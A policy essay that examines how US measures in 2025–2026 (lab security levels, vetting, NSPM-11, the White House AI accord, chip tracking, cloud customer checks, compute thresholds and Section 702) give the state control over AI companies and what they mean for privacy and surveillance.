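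Nevo proposed developing the tools for SL5 over two or three years and deciding later whether to require them, pay for them or leave them voluntary. Much of the visible work since then has been planning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a non-profit project in which more than 50 participants, including laboratory decision-makers and national security leaders, are drawing up a technical plan. The project can't compel anyone to follow that plan. If the Financial Times was right to put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3, they remain two levels below SL5, for which Nevo thinks state help is essential.

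RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels from model weights to know-how, such as a better training method, and identifies 44 ways to steal it. An engineer can give away some of these insights in a short conversation, and a visitor can read others off a screen. To protect them, a laboratory has to pay attention to what its staff say and whom they meet, whereas it can protect a file by restricting access to a few machines. RAND calls the framework descriptive, not a recommendation, but a laboratory that applied the higher levels would probably watch its employees far more closely than one that protected only its weights.

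### From protection to control

How much control the state gains from a security measure depends on whether officials get a veto, information or only influence. A company can ignore influence, at some risk to its relations with the government, but must comply with a veto.

Vetting can give officials any of these, though the state gains nothing when a company checks its own applicants. Nevo proposes that CISA, the federal agency for infrastructure security, work with the Pentagon's vetting agency to design screening for people with access to sensitive AI systems. The essay says this might need exceptions to employment law and cites the rules for nuclear workers as a precedent. Those rules spread well beyond the people who handled plutonium. Officials gain influence by designing the checks, and they also gain information about employees if they carry them out.

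The government gains a veto over who can do a job once that job requires a security clearance. The executive can refuse or withdraw a clearance, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the courts have rarely examined its reasons. This power can be used politically. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned within days. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so its business carried on. An AI laboratory that needed clearances for several hundred researchers would be much more vulnerable to such an order.

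Compartments, which limit each employee to the projects he or she needs to know about, give the state no control as long as the company decides who has access. If the work were classified, government officials would decide. But they can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which is "born secret", and Congress has never given AI research that status. A company's own discoveries therefore can't be classified unless it makes them under a government contract or Congress changes the law, though the government can impose secrecy orders on patent applications.

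Classified threat briefings mainly pass information from the state to the company. Nevo proposes speeding up clearances for key staff so that they can attend. The briefings give officials influence because the people they brief can't easily check a warning or discuss it with uncleared colleagues. A chief executive who hears that a foreign intelligence service is inside the company's network will find it hard to refuse the recommended remedy, even though the law usually allows it. Companies also tend to tell officials what they find.

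A government-approved site would give the state much firmer control. Nevo proposes secure data centres that the government owns and runs in partnership with companies, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Only vetted people needed for the operation could enter. As the owner, the government could refuse entry or switch off the power, so officials could veto the model's use even if the company still owned the weights. The company could avoid that veto by keeping a second copy elsewhere, but thieves would then target that copy, so the company can't have both full protection at this level of security and full independence from the site's owner.

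Governments can also set conditions on release without gaining a veto. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes an order of 2 June that asks developers to show advanced models to the government early. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, officials get up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Fortune (2026) reported that even the draft was described as voluntary. Officials therefore gain information about what a model can do and a chance to ask for changes, but they would have a veto only if the developer needed a licence to proceed.

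### Secrecy inside the laboratories

Most of the security controls at AI laboratories are the laboratories' own, and the state gains nothing directly from them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, moved important technology to offline computers, blocked unapproved internet connections and limited which employees could discuss certain new models. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. It did not claim that these would stop the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted it. Nevo noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI's published plans named no concrete measures for comparable models.

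These measures affect whistleblowers differently. One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave its systems, and such a limit is very good at stopping theft of the weights but hardly affects a whistleblower. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a system let out only one gigabyte a day, copying that model would take about five and a half years, but a 100-kilobyte memo about a safety failure would use only one ten-thousandth of a day's allowance.

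Controls on ideas and conversations affect whistleblowers much more than controls on weights do. An employee in one compartment may never learn that colleagues in another found a danger. Logs of who opened a document also make it easy to identify the person who passed it on. But the logs can help a whistleblower too, since a company can't easily deny having known about a problem when they show that its managers read the report.

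Laboratories discouraged criticism before governments took much interest in their security. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. That April it had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who was accused of breaching secrecy although he had himself complained that security against foreign spies was poor. He said that he had earlier been warned for telling the board this, and that the company gave it as one reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said it had not dismissed him for raising the concern.

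The law gives AI employees some protection when they report wrongdoing. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred large developers from punishing staff who handle safety risks if they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Federal trade-secret law lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. If their work were classified, employees would have fewer people they could legally tell. A cleared contractor can take classified information to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not to an uncleared state regulator, and anyone who gives it to a reporter risks prosecution under the Espionage Act. If the government were misusing a model, employees would then depend on the kind of closed oversight that left most of Congress and the public unaware of PRISM.

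### One project or several

Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction of state control in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he wrote that some form of government project to build superintelligence would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to conclude that a start-up could not keep its secrets from China and should not command such a powerful weapon. He thought the leading companies might formally join through contracts or a joint venture, as defence firms do, but that a few hundred of their best researchers would move to a secure site. He welcomed this outcome because it would put superintelligence under an established chain of command.

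In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expected a more gradual change. They argued that an outright takeover would be legally and politically difficult and might make the companies less able to innovate. They thought the government was more likely to increase its control by combining measures such as security requirements, contracts, oversight of management and restrictions on who may use a model. No single measure would transfer ownership, so the public might not notice how much control the state had gained. But the theory is hard to test unless its supporters define where influence ends and nationalisation begins, because almost any new rule can be counted as evidence for it.

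Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it unclear whether centralisation would improve security in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. A single project gives thieves fewer places to attack and could make it easier for the state to concentrate its help, but it might also lead a rival state to attack earlier and harder. The government could also help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

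Merging AI companies into one project could raise or lower the risk of theft, as some invented figures show. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of losing their weights. The chance that at least one loses them, which is all a thief needs, is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A single project with the same defences would have a 20 per cent risk. But if its importance attracted an attack three times as likely to succeed, the risk would be 60 per cent, higher than before the merger. If the government instead helped all three companies halve their individual risks, the combined risk would fall to about 27 per cent. Real risks are not independent, because one foreign intelligence service may use the same method against every company, and this weakens the case for merging them.

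Hadshar and Davidson identified the loss of checks on power as the main drawback of a single project. While several companies compete, customers and employees can leave one for another, outsiders can compare the companies' claims, and the government can regulate them without depending on any one of them. A single project would combine the regulator with the only developer, and a small group in charge of it might control the most capable system in the West. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising was a bad idea. Their argument about power seems stronger than any available argument about security, because the loss of rival projects would be certain, while the gain in protection would depend on how a foreign state reacted.

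Another proposal is for democracies to own some AI. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that the US government should build its own models and computing capacity, and also regulate the private industry. Relying on a few contractors would leave national security dependent on those companies' interests. A civilian agency that answers to an elected legislature could run the project, so public ownership need not put security institutions in control.

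In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights anyone may download. Because the weights are public, there is no need to vet researchers for access to them. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, and its developers could publish it partly because it was not especially dangerous. Public ownership would help citizens decide what a model was for, but a model that foreign states badly wanted to steal would need the same clearances and compartments as a private one, and its staff would still be under surveillance.

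### What the government did in 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, three days after the order on early access. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's aims as faster government adoption of AI and better protection of frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains instructions to officials. It gave defence, energy and intelligence leaders 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. Agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint tests, help vet personnel and strengthen data centres. This list closely resembles Nevo's, but companies can decline the help.

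The memorandum has more force over companies that sell AI to the government. Agencies must use "contractual clauses or other means" to prevent companies from disabling or materially modifying, without federal knowledge and approval, any system that national security staff depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days.

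That is the clearest veto in these documents, but the government holds it as a customer, not because weights are protected. A company could presumably keep a separate version for the government and change its public models as it liked. It could also refuse the contracts, though it would lose a large customer and perhaps some goodwill, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates.

Civil-liberties groups criticized the safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, but it includes a disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable in court. That disclaimer is standard in presidential directives, and people can still sue under the Constitution and existing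 statutes. A classified annex, which officials had to issue within 90 days, creates more uncertainty because the public can't tell what it requires of agencies or what they may in turn ask of their contractors.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits, within a framework of self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it nonbinding. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December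 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. Its statement mentioned no penalty for missing either deadline.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, using his preferred name for AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology work. Putting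 an intelligence chief in charge makes the government more likely to treat AI as a security matter but gives him no new authority over companies.

The task force has nonetheless spoken as though it had powers of its own. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders telling AI companies that delayed notification of incidents "will not be tolerated". The Pentagon's Emil Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Yet the first official meeting, on 15 October, discussed no new laws or rules. For now the warning relies on powers the government already has, such as the FTC's authority to investigate companies and agencies' freedom to buy from other suppliers.

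In November the Justice Department added its own task force, which will work with Clayton's. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who compromise American AI. Prosecutors can use the courts to compel people, but only under laws Congress has already passed.

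| Measure | Whom it binds | What officials gain |
|---|---|---|
| Early-access order, 2 June | Federal agencies; developers only if they take part | Information before release |
| Memorandum 11, 5 June | Federal agencies; contractors through their contracts | A veto over changes to systems the government relies on; information from willing partners |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nobody in law | Influence over audits and internal controls |
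| Super Intelligence Force, October | Nobody outside government | Influence; information if companies report incidents |
| Justice Department task force, November | Nobody beyond existing criminal law | Better coordination of investigations |

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but policy in 2026 was not heading towards a single project. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to buy advanced models from multiple vendors and criticises earlier governments for depending on single vendors. Soft nationalisation describes the year better, because officials gained early access, contract terms and closer contact with the companies without taking them over. But nothing in the table lets officials decide what a laboratory trains, whom it hires or when it releases a model to the public. Emergency powers can go further, as a separate June order on Anthropic's models showed.

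The accord may yet become compulsory. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this arrangement from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such a body for stockbrokers and approves its rules. Most American brokers that deal with the public must belong to it by law. An AI version with compulsory membership could decide how laboratories vet their staff and store their weights, and could shut out a developer that refused, even though every laboratory remained privately owned.

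## Does monitoring computing power mean monitoring its users?

Governments can monitor computing power without monitoring the people who use it. The American measures in force or close to it mostly identify machines and the companies that own or rent large numbers of them. They would reach many more people if officials lowered the amount of compute that triggers a check or began to inspect what customers run.

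| Measure | What it reveals | Who receives the information | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | Export officials; chip makers | Sellers and owners of data-centre chips |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is now | The chip maker; officials who audit it | Data-centre operators, so far outside the US |
| Cloud customer check | A customer's identity and owners, sometimes its purpose | The cloud provider; its chip suppliers; officials on request | Companies that rent many chips, or smaller customers if the threshold is low |
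| Workload monitoring | Whether a customer is training AI, and on what scale; with deeper inspection, the content | The cloud provider; a regulator if the law requires reports | Large customers, or potentially everyone who uses an AI service |

### Chip registries

A chip registry ties each advanced AI chip to an owner. The maker gives every chip a serial number and records the first buyer, and each later seller reports the transfer. An inspector can then visit a data centre, count the chips and ask about any that are missing.

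Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry as one option. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. A registry limited to them would be narrow, like the rules for pathogen laboratories, and would exclude phones, laptops and game consoles. It would name companies, but it would not show who rents their chips or for what.

Parts of such a registry are appearing. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A US rule from the same month requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned recipients are exempt, but the exemption requires monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce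 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The main danger of a registry is to the owners of the computing power. Cloud companies often keep the location and capacity of their largest sites secret, and Sastry and colleagues warn that storing this information in one place would attract thieves. After the drone strikes in the Gulf, a leaked registry could also help attackers choose targets.

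### Location checks

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent must have come from within 200 kilometres. A secret key inside the chip signs the reply, which stops another machine from answering in its place. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there.

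Cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so the location estimate is approximate. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to identify a building, or even to tell central Singapore from Johor Bahru across the Malaysian border. The estimate also doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom.

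Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already has a tool that can do this. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) describes Fleet Intelligence as software that customers install to monitor the condition, inventory and location of their chips. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, mainly for managing data centres, and did not automatically receive location data from every user. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the tool to combat smuggling, but gave no start date. The tool covers about 100,000 chips, and US government auditors will be able to use its location data.

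Maintenance software has therefore become a way to enforce export controls. Koops would probably not call this function creep, since Nvidia announced the change and customers can object to it. Those customers have little bargaining power, though, because few other companies sell comparable chips.

Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, shortly after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version did not require location tracking or a remote off switch. The bill accepted some existing security practices and let the commerce secretary waive parts of the rules. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,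 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that companies could comply through inspections, their own attestations or timed signals.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which applies to chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The text would not cover a chip in Virginia or an American who rents one there. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. If the act becomes law, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to impose the requirement.

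The industry has made conflicting statements about whether tracking works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. He has nothing in writing, but the announcement about Fleet Intelligence supports his account.

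China objected to the idea before any of this had happened. On 31 July 2025, two months after members of Congress introduced the act, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for Chinese customers. The regulator pointed to American calls for tracking features and to claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained one. China also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

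The regulator's suspicion was still reasonable in one respect, since a buyer can't easily confirm that a chip able to report its location has no hidden functions. Sastry and colleagues describe a much stronger system in which a regulator keeps renewing a digital licence, and a chip without a valid licence slows down or stops. They warn that a government could abuse this system and that an attacker could use it to disable computers that people's safety depends on. A chip can answer a timed message without giving anyone the ability to disable it. But any operator who installs the tracking software has to trust whoever writes its updates.

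### Checks on cloud customers

Know-your-customer rules are meant to catch companies that rent restricted chips, which tracking can't do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes checks on a customer's identity, ultimate owners, key personnel and stated reason for renting the chips.

Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a large amount of compute to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another listed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported by The Vanguard USA. Renting that many chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million a year, so the companies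 BIS is looking for are fairly large.

To find them, however, a data centre has to ask other customers about their owners. BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten notes that if the data centre refuses to supply the information, the law presumes the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company, so the questions extend to customers' own clients.

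The customer gives this information to the data centre, which passes it to the chip supplier, and BIS can demand to see the supplier's records. Unlike bank reports, which go to a central government database, these records mostly stay with companies, so they are harder for officials to search for other purposes.

That may be hard to maintain if customers evade the rule. Ansari points out that a customer can divide its work among several providers, none of which sees the total. Providers could catch this by checking smaller customers and comparing their lists, but that would create something like the banks' shared system. A rule that officials can't enforce does little for security, so if evasion becomes common, officials will have a good argument for pooling the records.

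BIS also gained authority without going through Congress. It had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Apparently thinking it needed a new law, it then backed the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority under existing law. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

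The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS doesn't have to consult the public before issuing such rules, and the courts have only limited power to review them. The rule is better evidence of concentrated power than of surveillance, because the executive claimed an authority it had been asking Congress to grant. Congress may still settle the question. Eastland reports that the defence package also contains the AI Overwatch Act, with provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.

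### Workload monitoring

Cloud providers already record how customers use their chips so that they can send bills and detect fraud. They track the number and type of chips each customer uses, how long the customer uses them, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. These records can show that a customer is probably training a large model without showing what the model contains.

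Software can make the inference automatically. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The tests did not include customers who were disguising their work, and accuracy falls when someone splits a training run across several providers. Errors would also affect honest customers. At a 5 per cent error rate, a provider that ran a million jobs a month (a hypothetical figure) would misclassify 50,000 of them.

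Electricity use is easier to observe from outside but reveals less. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation can draw as much power for as long, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitors would confuse the two.

Inspecting the content is a much greater intrusion. It could expose a company's code and data on a cluster that trains models. If the cluster runs a chatbot, inspection could expose what people type, including questions about their health or politics, and a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. None of the American measures described above requires such inspection. Regulators who only want to know how much compute someone used don't need it, so a law could let them collect usage totals and forbid them to read anything else.

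### Who falls under a threshold

Sastry and colleagues propose five limits to reduce the risks that compute controls pose to privacy, commercial secrets and the balance of power. Governments should exempt small-scale and consumer computing, use technology that protects privacy, and apply compute controls only to harms so large that punishing someone afterwards would be inadequate. Regulators should review thresholds at least once a year. The law should also restrict what information regulators can request and provide safeguards such as judicial review, public reports and protection for whistleblowers.

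The exemption for small users does the most to protect the public, and its scope depends on the threshold officials set. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Only a few companies and governments could spend that on one run.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, but they based this on a run a fifth as large. At the prices they used, the full number would have cost about $500 million. Even a fixed threshold covers more customers as computing gets cheaper, just as inflation has lowered the real value of the $10,000 limit for bank reports.

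A threshold set to track a particular capability would fall much faster, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A regulator that wants to catch every model that can help someone design a pathogen, for example, has to keep lowering the threshold.

| Years from now | Cost of a run at the threshold if the compute needed falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
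|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | $140 million |
| 1 | $46 million | $23 million |
| 3 | $5 million | $640,000 |
| 5 | $0.6 million | $18,000 |

After five years at the threefold rate, the check would cover start-ups and well-funded university groups. At the sixfold rate it would also cover small businesses and some hobbyists, so a check on AI developers would have become a check on a large part of the computing public. These figures assume constant chip prices, so actual costs would probably fall further.

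Both rates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. This means the compute needed falls about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After five years, the cost would be between about $34,000 and $7 million. A sixfold annual fall is just outside the range. Some later estimates that compare models by their test scores are sixfold or higher, but they are even less certain because many developers no longer publish how much compute they used.

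Such gains also may not apply to small projects. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured improvement appears only at large scale, and that small models have improved more slowly. The $18,000 figure is therefore an extreme case, and nobody knows whether either rate will last for five years.

A regulator can avoid this outcome by covering only the most advanced models and raising the threshold as the frontier moves, which would keep the number of monitored customers small. But older capabilities do not become harmless when someone builds a better model. The repealed US reporting duty for large training runs reflected this concern by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, or about $140,000 at the prices used here. Sastry and colleagues think other policies will have to deal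 with dangerous models that need little compute. That seems right, because a compute check that covered everyone would lose its main advantage over ordinary surveillance.

### Confirming a fact without seeing the work

Some researchers hope to answer regulators' questions about a workload without showing them the workload. Suppose the law requires a safety audit for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer says its run used 6 × 10²⁵. In one possible design, a protected part of each chip would count operations and regularly take a fingerprint of the model weights. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Nobody can work out the weights from it. The chip would sign the counts and fingerprints with a key that the chip's owner can't copy.

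A sealed program, which both the regulator and the developer had inspected beforehand, would add up the counts and check that the fingerprints led in an unbroken sequence to the finished model. It would report only whether the total was below the limit. The regulator would verify the signature and learn this result without seeing the weights, the training data or the code.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace some of the trust in hardware. They let one person prove to another that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. They work for small models but are still far too slow for the largest training runs.

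The idea has a precedent in arms control. Researchers have developed "information barriers" that let an inspector confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggests that auditors might also be able to run sophisticated tests on a model without access to its weights.

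Much of the technology for on-chip monitoring is unproven. H100 chips already count operations and network traffic, but these counters were designed for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, using less than 1 per cent of its transistors. Ansari reports that no working prototype of such on-chip controls exists. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips.

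The hardware would also have to withstand tampering by its owner, who can take it apart. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Ansari argues that chips don't have to be unbreakable if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. That standard is easier to meet, but inspectors would need access to the building where the chips are kept.

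A signed record also can't prove that a developer used no other chips. The regulator would still need a registry or some other way to find undeclared clusters, so privacy-preserving verification would probably supplement the other measures rather than replace them.

Restricting officials to yes-or-no answers does not protect privacy if they can ask whatever they like, because twenty such answers are enough to single out one item among a million. A regulator could use the same method to find out whether a training run exceeded a limit or whether its data included a particular person's messages. The law would have to fix the permitted questions in advance, and an independent party would have to check the program that answers them.

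O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed mechanisms could help governments watch citizens and suppress legitimate activity. It is unclear how much these mechanisms would add to what governments can already do. Courts can already order cloud providers to hand over billing records, and a government that wants to watch a campaigner will learn far more from the campaigner's phone than from a count of chip operations. This reply works well for location checks but less well for chips that report on workloads, because they would reveal activity inside privately owned clusters, where no cloud provider keeps records.

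### Section 702 and data centres

American intelligence agencies can already obtain communications from data centres under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets them compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. They use it against hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). The agencies also collect messages from Americans who are in contact with those people, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

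The power applies only to an "electronic communication service provider", and in 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company did not meet the definition. An appeals court agreed the next year. The published rulings concealed what the company did, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that the dispute concerned data centres for cloud computing. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition to include any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and some community facilities.

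An agency can therefore go to the company that owns the building and machines, even if another company runs the service and deals with the users. The users would not know, and the company running the service might not either. Encryption limits what the building's owner can hand over, though it helps less when a computer has to decrypt data to process it. The definition probably also covers companies that host AI services, so an agency could seek the prompts of a foreigner it was targeting abroad.

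Senator Ron Wyden called the change a terrifying expansion of surveillance. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case, but the government has kept that type classified, so the public can't check whether the department has kept its promise. Later in 2024, the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to put a narrower definition into law, but the final defence bill left it out.

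Congress's widening of Section 702 shows how a power written for telephone and email companies can come to include data centres. As people put more of their work and private conversations into AI services, the same wording will give agencies access to more, even if Congress never changes it again. But Congress did not widen Section 702 to protect AI infrastructure, so the change does not show that such protection leads to surveillance.

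The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Three days earlier, Congress extended Section 702 until the end of the month, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026), and later added a 45-day extension. The House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). Talks then broke down after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, the first time Congress had missed the deadline since 2008, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026).

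Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed, because the surveillance court had approved a year of it in March and the law lets such approvals run their full term. Companies that refuse to comply still risk fines of $250,000 a day. Jay Clayton, who has since become director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. Surveillance could run for another nine months after this sunset, whereas the sunset clause for chemical plants ended inspections and vetting at once.

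The delay may still give reformers some leverage. Intelligence officials want Congress to renew the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that civil-liberties groups oppose attaching the renewal to the defence bill and want a separate vote on requiring a warrant before anyone searches the collected data for information about Americans. The court's approval runs out on 17 March 2027, and without a new law the agencies would then have to stop collecting under Section 702.

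## Which emergency powers reach AI infrastructure, and do they lapse?

The American powers that have constrained AI companies most since 2023 can be used without declaring a national emergency. Officials changed their minds and ended some orders made under these powers within weeks or months, while another order remains in force as judges consider it. The powers themselves last much longer because Congress either keeps renewing them or gave them no end date.

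An emergency power lets the executive act faster or go further than ordinary law allows once someone declares or certifies a threat. A declaration is public and covers the whole country, whereas certification may only require an official to sign a finding about one company. Certification was the route that mattered most to AI developers in 2026.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, to steer industry towards military needs. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III pays for new capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to demand information from industry. According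 to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress dropped four other parts in 1953, including the power to requisition property. A president therefore can't use the DPA to seize a data centre.

The president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act whenever he "deems" it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Since 2003, the legal definition of national defence has included protecting critical infrastructure. He could, for example, order a cloud company to run a Pentagon job first, and start-ups that had rented the same chips would have to wait. To control how chips are distributed across the civilian market, he would also have to find that they were scarce and essential to defence. Commerce Department rules let companies refuse a priority order for something they don't supply.

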